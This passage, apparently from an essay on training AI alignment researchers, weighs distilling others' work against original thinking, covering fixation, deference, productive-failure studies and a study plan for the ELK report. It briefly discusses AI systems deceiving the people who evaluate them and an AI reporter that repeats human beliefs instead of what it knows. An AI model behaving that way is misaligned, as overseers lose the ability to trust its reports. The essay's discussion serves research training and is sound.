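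Some experimenters also report that people produce fewer ideas after seeing an example, and conclude that the example limits their creativity. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly (2016), in *Fluency Results in Design Fixation Experiments*, suggest instead that a detailed example encourages people to give similar detail in their own ideas. Someone who spends three minutes sketching each idea can produce ten in half an hour, while someone who spends six minutes on each can produce only five but may be just as creative.

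*Idea fixation in design* notes that the main early experiments used pictures. A distiller works with text, and for much longer. Long study might worsen fixation by making the author's concepts so familiar. It might also reduce fixation, because a distiller has to ask what each part of the argument is for, and a designer who asked that about a faulty coffee cup might notice the fault. The experiments don't settle this, because they tested people who saw an example but didn't have to explain it. Distillers also can't rely on their own impressions of whether they are fixated. An eye-tracking study of designers found large discrepancies between what they remembered looking at, what they had actually looked at, and the features they fixated on.

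The ELK contest shows how hard it is to recognise fixation in research. All the entrants had to deal with the report's counterexamples, and the Alignment Research Center had already considered most of the approaches they submitted. The report may have steered entrants toward these approaches, or perhaps there are only a few obvious ones, which entrants would have found from any description of the problem. Telling which explanation is right would require a comparison group that learned about the problem from a different description, and the contest had none.

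Explaining several authors' work should also reduce the danger. Hallgren argued that distillation lets researchers try more ways of looking at a problem, so someone who explains three competing approaches may think more freely than someone who has thought of only one. Experts in AI safety disagree enough that a distiller who explains two of them will often find that they can't both be right.

### Refine, a programme for new research directions

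In 2022, Adam Shimi started the Refine programme at Conjecture, an AI company in London, to produce researchers with radically different agendas. Other programmes mostly placed newcomers under established researchers. Shimi thought that knowing the usual alignment concepts could help people get started but also limit what seemed sensible to them. He liked the story of a juggler who took his moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punching machine instead of from other jugglers.

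Shimi also had practical reasons. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which explains the thinking behind Refine, says that newcomers wrongly believe they must master mathematics and philosophy first. It adds that those who start alone get almost no feedback, because even established researchers get little on the Alignment Forum and newcomers usually don't know anyone to ask. On this view, a newcomer who has never distilled anything may still abandon an original idea because nobody has responded to it.

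Fellows were to spend three months in London. They would use the first month to study the assumptions behind existing approaches, and the other two to invent, test, and drop or change their own research directions. Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* describes what happened to the five people in the first group. Two were pursuing their own research directions, though these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still developing a direction, one had found a neglected way of helping the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more first. Shimi scored this as zero out of five by his original standard.

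The fellows did benefit from the programme. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the fellows understood the problem deeply by the end. All five fellows said they would highly recommend the programme.

With five fellows and no comparison group, Refine can't show much about crowding out. Even if each fellow had a 45% chance of meeting the target, all five would miss it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Some fellows had also worked in alignment before, so Refine didn't test what people do when they haven't yet absorbed the field's ideas.

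Shimi attributed the result partly to recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, which gave him a fairly uniform set of applicants and no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought the fellows should have begun by surveying the state of the art broadly and finding as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment. So after running a programme for original thinkers, he wanted them to spend more time on other people's work, as long as they spent it looking for faults. He came to doubt the programme's goal itself, and didn't plan a second group.

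### Deferring to respected researchers

A distiller may have plenty of ideas but not trust them when they conflict with a famous researcher's. Turner says he used to read through a "status lens". When something by a high-status person confused him, he assumed he was misreading it and skipped over it.

He stopped doing this in 2022. Soon afterwards, he read a text that attributed to Pavlov the claim that dogs don't have to learn to salivate when they see food. He doubted it, because dogs would have to be born able to recognise food by sight. After about eight minutes of searching, he found Pavlov's original lectures, which describe puppies that were raised for months on only milk and did not salivate when they first saw bread or meat. The text was a bad distillation, and he discovered this by checking the source, as a good distiller should.

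Turner had picked up the habit of deferring while doing original research and proving new theorems. Avoiding distillation would not have protected him.

In the discussion of Turner's post, another researcher says that early in their PhD, when a paper or talk confused them, the mistake was usually theirs. Deferring to a paper and checking it can both make sense. Suppose a newcomer finds ten suspicious steps in respected papers, and only one is a real mistake. Someone who always defers will be right nine times out of ten but will miss the real mistake. If each check takes eight minutes, as Turner's did, finding it takes at most 80 minutes. Many checks in alignment would take much longer, but a distiller has to do some of them anyway to explain the steps.

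Imitating a researcher might be riskier than explaining their work. While teaching at MATS in 2022, Wentworth ran exercises in which participants learned to predict what he or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known early writer on AI risk, would say about an idea. He called this training a "shoulder advisor". Jan Kulveit replied that people must keep such advisors at a distance from their own thinking. He suspected that alignment research had on average suffered because too many people had trained an imaginary Yudkowsky, which led them to think in a crude version of his concepts.

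Wentworth answered that he had chosen the exercise to keep his views separate from the participants'. Outside the exercise, he gave them little feedback on their ideas so that they wouldn't get used to deferring to him. When he disagreed with one participant, the participant would sometimes say that their "John model" had predicted this. This is good evidence that someone can learn to state a view accurately and still reject it. As Wentworth admitted, it is weaker evidence on Kulveit's point, because people can reject all of a researcher's conclusions and still divide up the problem the same way.

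Radford Neal worried about a newcomer suggesting one idea after another while a more experienced mentor explains why each won't work. If one of those explanations is wrong, the newcomer may never notice, and Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. Wentworth said he wasn't proposing this, and that newcomers should look for holes in their own plans, preferably with people at their own level. But Neal's point also applies to distillers. An independent distiller who works from published papers can disagree with little embarrassment, whereas an adjunct distiller depends on the researcher whose ideas they explain.

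Deference can also harm a field even when no individual researcher seems badly affected. Suppose each of ten researchers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a popular argument. If they examine it independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all learned the argument from the same explanation and miss the same flaws, the chance could be as high as 20%. For real researchers, the chance is somewhere between these two figures.

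Another commenter on Wentworth's post, GeneSmith, feared that talented students would compete for places on training programmes that gave them all the same plausible explanations. Applications to one training programme, MATS, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In a comment from September 2025, a senior researcher from another discipline argued that insiders in a young field think too much alike and should bring in experienced outsiders to work alongside them. The commenter acknowledged a personal interest, as an outsider looking for a way in. Widely read distillations could make insiders' ideas even more similar, or could give outsiders enough background to challenge those ideas.

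### Hyvärinen's two ways of discussing AI safety

Hyvärinen's account shows that someone can explain arguments frankly in one setting and defer in another. When she summarised a well-known book on superintelligence for friends, she wrote that some of it was so strange that she now took AI risk less seriously, but she praised its explanation of why the obvious solutions don't work. Describing the author's views doesn't seem to have stopped her from judging them.

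She took the course in what she called her "AI safety compatible" mode, using the right jargon and speaking of AI safety as something "we" should work on. She found that only the opinions she had in this mode changed, while her own stayed the same. After each meeting, she was relieved that nobody had noticed.

Wentworth describes something similar in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023). A LARP is a live-action role-playing game, and he thinks many people in technical jobs are acting out an expertise they don't have. He blames the expectation that they should already know what they are doing, which leaves them little room to learn. He advises them to admit that they are still learning and to investigate surprises until they understand them. He argues that even a wrong model helps, because someone in a dark room who believes there is a wall can test where it is instead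 of repeatedly bumping into it.

By this standard, writing a distillation could either hide a lack of understanding or help fix it. A writer can fluently repeat an expert's phrases without understanding them. But a writer who says "I don't see why this step follows" has made it acceptable to still be learning, and may get an answer.

Hyvärinen's questions improved the course even while she was still trying to understand other people's arguments. The curriculum described an AI system as learning to deceive the person evaluating it. She objected that the person had simply been bad at labelling images, and that it was important to distinguish this from deliberate deception. The course's designer thanked her and replaced the passage with a more careful one.

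She also learned to argue with people who dismissed the danger. A popular online course from her university taught that a superintelligent system would be clever enough to know that people didn't want the planet turned into a paper clip factory. She had once found this plausible, but could now explain why a system that understood people's wishes might not act on them. A reader replied that if she kept going, she might discover assumptions the field had left unstated, or a flaw in its case.

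### When research crowds out explaining

Research can also crowd out explanation, if people who could explain well choose to do research instead. Olah and Carter's complaint that distillers have no career path suggests this happens, and status may be part of the reason.

The people who ran these programmes faced the same choice. Wentworth thought, very tentatively, that his part of MATS had saved the typical participant about three years of development. When a reader asked whether improving and expanding it wasn't clearly worth more than his research, he still preferred the research, because he thought the field couldn't grow much without better foundations, and he hoped to hand over most of the teaching. Shimi gave up Refine to concentrate on his own research, having decided that he was worse at building the field than most people who did it. Both had sensible reasons, and both were teaching,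 not writing distillations. But each expected his own research to do more good than helping newcomers, and if most researchers make the same choice, the field will have too few people to explain things.

Pay also slightly favored independent work over explaining. Refine offered its fellows about $3,000 a month after tax, plus housing and travel, somewhat more than AISafety.info paid people to write explanations.

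Even original work can crowd out independent thinking. In 2019, Daniel Filan advised Turner to put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and kept proving theorems, which was more comfortable. He later thought he should have tried anyway, and that he had stayed with his research topics too long. So a field can have too many beginners writing thin explanations and too few experienced researchers explaining how everything fits together.

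### How to measure crowding out

Nobody in these discussions cites a study that measured crowding out among alignment trainees. Refine and the Berkeley contest had no comparison groups, and Wentworth's figure of three years is a personal impression, so an experiment could give better evidence than any of these.

Researchers could test for crowding out by randomly assigning newcomers to spend 40 hours either distilling a report or writing their own argument about the same problem. A third group would carry on as planned, because crowding out depends on what people would otherwise have done. A month later, and again after a year, everyone would write a research proposal on a new problem. Specialists would rate each proposal for originality and soundness after names and any mention of the earlier task had been removed. The researchers would also need to follow up with people who stopped writing,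 since those who gave up on their own ideas wouldn't submit proposals.

The same experiment could separate the causes. Diaries would show how many hours people spent on their own questions. To test for fixation, the researchers could give each distiller one of two reports that approach the problem differently, then check whether their proposals borrow more from the report they explained than from the other. This comparison would control for ideas that most people would have had anyway. To test for deference, the researchers could ask everyone to assess a short argument containing a deliberate mistake, attributed to a famous researcher for half the participants and to an unknown one for the rest. If only distillers missed the mistake more often when the famous name was attached, explaining would have made them more deferential.

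Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take 64 people per group, or 192 across three groups, by the rule of thumb of 16/*d*² people per group, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take 400 per group. The smaller study would still need almost forty times as many people as Refine had, but only about as many as the ELK contest had entries.

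## In what order should a newcomer do the two?

Someone who reads a report before thinking about its problem may find it hard to see past the author's approach. A newcomer could instead try the problem first, then explain the report, then argue with it. Education researchers have tested trying the problem first, mostly in maths and science classes, by comparing students who attempt a problem before a lesson with students who have the lesson first.

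### Attempting the problem first

Manu Kapur, who studies learning at ETH Zurich, calls one version of this "productive failure". Students try as many approaches as they can to a problem that depends on an idea they haven't learned yet. Most of these approaches fail. A teacher then compares them with the standard solution and shows what the students missed. Trying the problem first should help students recall what they already know and notice its limits.

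Supporters of cognitive load theory think the teacher should show a beginner a fully worked solution first. Because working memory is limited, they think a beginner who searches blindly for a solution has little attention left for learning.

He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) tested both predictions in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* They randomly divided 367 students on an introductory biology course into two groups. One group watched 26 minutes of video about the weak attractions between charged parts of molecules, then spent up to 25 minutes working out how two mutations would change the attractions inside a protein. The other group tried the problem before watching the video.

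Students who started with the problem averaged only 0.9 points out of 16 on it, compared with 2.7 for those who had seen the video. But on a later test with similar problems they averaged 6.3 out of 24, against 5.1 for the others, an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations. He and colleagues then ran almost the same experiment with 138 biochemistry students, who knew more about the topic. This time those who saw the video first did better, averaging 10.7 against 9.5 for those who tried the problem first. On less familiar problems, the order made no significant difference in either course.

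The timetable may explain part of the first result. Everyone took the test on the sixth day. The video-first group had watched the video on the second day and the problem-first group on the fourth or fifth, so the problem-first group probably remembered it better. This can't explain the second result, in which the students who had watched more recently did worse. The two courses also differed in ways other than what students knew about the topic, so the reversal may have another cause.

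Earlier experiments don't settle which order is better. In a school physics class, Zhang and Sweller found that teaching first worked better for novices and less well for advanced students, but their experiment, described by He and colleagues, had only 47 participants. In a large biology course, Chowrira and colleagues found that trying first helped students at every level of achievement, especially the weakest.

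Sinha and Kapur (2019), in *When Productive Failure Fails*, collected 60 comparisons between trying first and having the lesson first. Trying first did significantly better in 36 of them and worse in 7. In 2021, they combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. On tests of understanding and of applying an idea to new problems, the average effect was 0.36 in favour of trying first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). On tests of carrying out a standard procedure, there was practically no difference (−0.03). Children in the second to fifth grades did very slightly better with the lesson first.

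After allowing for publication bias, they put the true effect at 0.87. This is surprising, because correcting for journals' preference for striking results normally makes an average smaller. Their method used only the statistically significant results, which tend to come from studies with larger effects, so 0.36 is the safer figure. Kapur was also evaluating a method he had developed himself. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons were about maths or physics, and very few involved postgraduates or professionals, so the average may not apply to an adult reading about alignment.

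### When trying first fails

Sinha and Kapur looked for differences between the comparisons in which trying first worked and those in which it didn't.

| Result | Comparisons | Teaching built on students' attempts | Students worked in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying first did better | 36 | 23 | 25 |
| No significant difference | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| Lesson first did better | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The table suggests that a failed attempt helps mainly when someone then shows the learner why it failed. However, most of the studies that followed Kapur's design closely were classroom studies in which the two groups could differ in other ways, such as having different teachers. Good teachers might explain some of the pattern.

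Sinha and Kapur also expect trying first to fail when learners can't tell from the task which of their attempts were wrong, or when they give up on hard problems because they mainly want to look capable. Beginners probably lose little by accepting a hint. In 13 comparisons between students who had help during their first attempt and students who didn't, those without help did better in only 2 and worse in 4.

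The attempt may not even need to be the learner's own. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, say there is no conclusive evidence that the benefit comes from generating one's own solutions. If it doesn't, a newcomer who can't think of an approach to ELK (the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows) could study one of the failed contest entries instead.

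A newcomer who reads the ELK report alone can still get some of the feedback a teacher would give. The report covers so many plausible strategies that the newcomer's first guess will often appear there in some form, along with the reason it fails. Few alignment posts are written this way, so with most sources the newcomer would need a person for that feedback.

### How much guidance to use

Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that strong guidance that helps beginners may lose its value for more knowledgeable learners or even make them learn less. These learners have to match each step of an explanation against what they already know, which takes up attention. Experimenters more often find a partial version of the effect, in which guidance clearly helps one group and makes no significant difference to the other.

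A newcomer to ELK may need a step-by-step explanation of why two reporters can get the same training score. Someone who has spent a month inventing counterexamples would have to read through the whole explanation to find the one step they disagree with. How much guidance someone needs depends on how well they know the topic, so an experienced programmer can still need a beginner's explanation of ELK. They may need less guidance after a week, but they will need it again when they move on to infra-Bayesianism.

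This fits the climate-change essays, in which only students who already knew a lot could benefit from arguing. It fits less well with He and colleagues' biology students, who knew little and still gained from trying first. But those students spent 25 minutes on a problem nobody expected them to solve, were told that a correct answer wasn't the goal, and didn't have to defend their answers. Perhaps beginners can safely guess early if they wait to build a full argument until they know more.

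### How some writers started

Mark Xu distilled other researchers' ideas before co-writing the ELK report. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, also started with other people's work. In the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, he tells the blogger Adam Mastroianni that he spent a long time writing for Wikipedia, to share knowledge and give readers good references. He left partly because other editors disliked the quotations he liked to include, and because anyone could delete an article years after he had written it. He also wanted to publish his own analysis and experiments, and Wikipedia only accepts summaries of what others have published. He thinks successful bloggers have usually had a similar apprenticeship.

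His best-known argument, that progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power, took much longer to develop. He traces it to things he was reading around 2011. He kept noticing results that fitted, but he didn't put the argument together until 2020, when the paper on the language model GPT-3 appeared.

Others started with their own ideas, like the student who won a prize for whitelisting. Karnofsky also commits to a view early, though he had a lot of practice investigating unfamiliar subjects by the time he described this method.

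These careers are weak evidence about which order works best, because we hear mainly from people who succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 newcomers start by explaining and 20 by arguing, and that one in ten of each group becomes a researcher. Of the 12 researchers, 10 would have started by explaining, even though the order made no difference. We would also need to know how the 108 who did not become researchers had started to compare the two groups' success rates.

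People who started and gave up would be hard to find. Gwern says at least five or six people told him they had started an experiment to prove him wrong about microdosing LSD, and he never heard from any of them again. Mastroianni remarked that all the writers he had spoken to that day read very widely, and wondered whether the event had selected for that. Gwern agreed that it was a big factor.

Gwern also suggests why some people finish so much more than others. A scientific paper needs an idea, an experiment, an analysis, a write-up, a submission and a successful review, and failing at any stage leaves nothing to publish. He compares a scientist who has a 50% chance of completing each stage with one who has a 60% chance, and says the second might publish ten papers for every one by the first. The six stages he lists would give a smaller ratio of

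(0.6 / 0.5)⁶ ≈ 3,

and it would take about 13 stages to reach ten. But even threefold is a big difference. Someone who is slightly better at finishing things may become well known whichever kind of writing they did first, and then recommend the order they happened to follow.

The same problem can affect figures from a whole class. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news item from ETH Zurich, describes a course in which students could try extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60 percent did, and their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the course's usual 55 percent. But these students had volunteered for the extra work, and students who volunteer would probably have done better than average anyway.

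### Forty hours on the ELK report

The following plan is an untested illustration, and the hours are guesses for someone who can follow technical writing but is new to ELK. As in the earlier example, the report takes 12 hours to understand. Before opening it, the learner promises to explain it to a particular person, say a friend called Priya who writes software and knows nothing about alignment. People seem to learn more when they study something in order to teach it.

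| Step | Hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problem statement, stopping before the proposed strategies | 3 | The learner finds out what a solution must do without seeing how others tried |
| Write a first guess | 3 | This shows them what they don't understand and gives them something to compare with the report |
| Read the rest (9 hours) and explain the report to Priya (7 hours) | 16 | They have to reconstruct the argument and invent examples for someone who can't fill in the gaps |
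| Have the explanation checked, and correct it | 5 | An objection based on a misreading would waste the next step |
| Return to the guess | 6 | They now know enough to see why it fails or how to improve it |
| Publish the explanation, with a separate section of disagreement | 7 | Strangers need more background than Priya, and they may find further mistakes |

Suppose the learner's first guess is to put a hundred cameras in the vault during training, so that the people labelling the scenes almost never make a mistake. The learner writes down why this should work, the weakest point they can see and how confident they are. Three hours is enough, because the guess will probably fail and spending longer on it might make it harder to give up.

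They then read the report's strategies and counterexamples. Next they explain the argument in private notes before writing anything for Priya, as the trainee teachers' results suggest. They leave the hundred cameras out of the draft for Priya.

When the learner returns to the guess, they should see its problem. The vault operator's labels failed to rule out a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts, and extra cameras can't rule it out either. It would report what a person watching all hundred screens would believe, so it would miss any attack that no person would recognise on any of them.

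The learner can now drop the guess or defend a narrower claim, such as that extra cameras would make dishonest answers rarer in practice, which could be true even though the strategy fails in the worst case. The narrower claim goes in its own section, so that a reader who rejects it can still use the explanation, and a specialist can confirm that the explanation is accurate without endorsing the claim. This order also follows the two-part instruction that Stadtler and colleagues gave their students.

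Many people won't finish all six steps. If they had an 80% chance of completing each one, only about 26% would finish (0.8⁶). With this order, people who stop early still benefit. Someone who stops after the second step has found some gaps in their knowledge, and someone who stops after the fourth has an explanation that at least one friend can use.

### Checking the explanation and the argument

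If the explanation is good, Priya should be able to use it to solve a case it doesn't mention. Suppose an AI system in a hospital predicts what the monitors will show. A nurse accidentally attaches a sick patient's sensors to a healthy visitor, and the readings look normal. Priya should recognize that an honest reporter would describe the patient as ill, while a reporter that imitates human beliefs would describe the patient as fine. She should also see that training only on patients whose condition the staff had verified wouldn't distinguish between the two reporters.

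She needs several cases, including some where both reporters give the same answer, or she could pass by always saying that they differ. If she only had to say whether they agreed, she would get four cases right by luck one time in sixteen. Passing would show that the explanation is clear, but it could still misreport its source. One of the report's authors, or someone else who knows the report well, should check the explanation for accuracy.

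A writer arguing a view should be able to name what would overturn it. For Marks's penalty, this was the predictor that stores sentences. The learner who defends extra cameras might say they would give up the claim if most of the attacks worth worrying about left no sign a person could recognise. "I would change my mind if experts disagreed" is too vague, because a critic wouldn't know what to look for. A writer who can't name anything probably needs a more precise claim.

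An argument can pass this test and still be wrong, because the writer may name an unlikely objection and miss an obvious one. They should therefore ask a critic what else would defeat the claim. Karnofsky lists the weaknesses in each of his drafts, and a critic can start from a list like that.

### What should change the mix

The more someone already knows about the topic, the fewer hours they need for explaining. A person who can state the report's main counterexamples from memory could cut the 16 hours to 4 and spend the other 12 on their own argument. Someone who can't follow even the problem statement should read a short explanation such as Hobbhahn's first, and limit the guess to an hour. Trying to explain the problem aloud is a better way to decide this than counting years of experience. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues combined 8,776 effect sizes in *Domain-specific prior knowledge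 and learning* and found that, on average, prior knowledge only weakly predicts how much people learn, though results vary widely. Prior knowledge can help learning in some ways and hinder it in others.

How well the source has already been explained matters too. The ELK report already has several good explanations, so writing another may help the learner more than its readers, and the learner could reasonably publish only a new example and the disagreement. A badly explained source might justify spending 25 of the 40 hours on the explanation. The first guess may then have to come later, because the learner can't attempt a problem until they have worked out what it is.

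If the author is willing to help, the learner should send a page of questions soon after the first reading rather than after finishing the draft. Misunderstandings are easier to fix then and take less of the author's time. Without the author's help, the learner should mark the passages they are unsure of and be more cautious in the section where they disagree with the source, since an apparent mistake may be their own misreading.

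The right mix also depends on the writer's goal. Someone who only wants to learn can stop after returning to the guess, about 33 hours in total. Someone who mainly wants to inform readers could skip that return and use its six hours to test the explanation on two or three more people like Priya. For someone who wants a research job, it makes sense to finish both, because the section of disagreement probably shows more of their own judgement, while the explanation is easier for an employer to check. It also helps to keep the first guess, so that they can show an interviewer what they thought at the start and explain which counterexample changed their mind.
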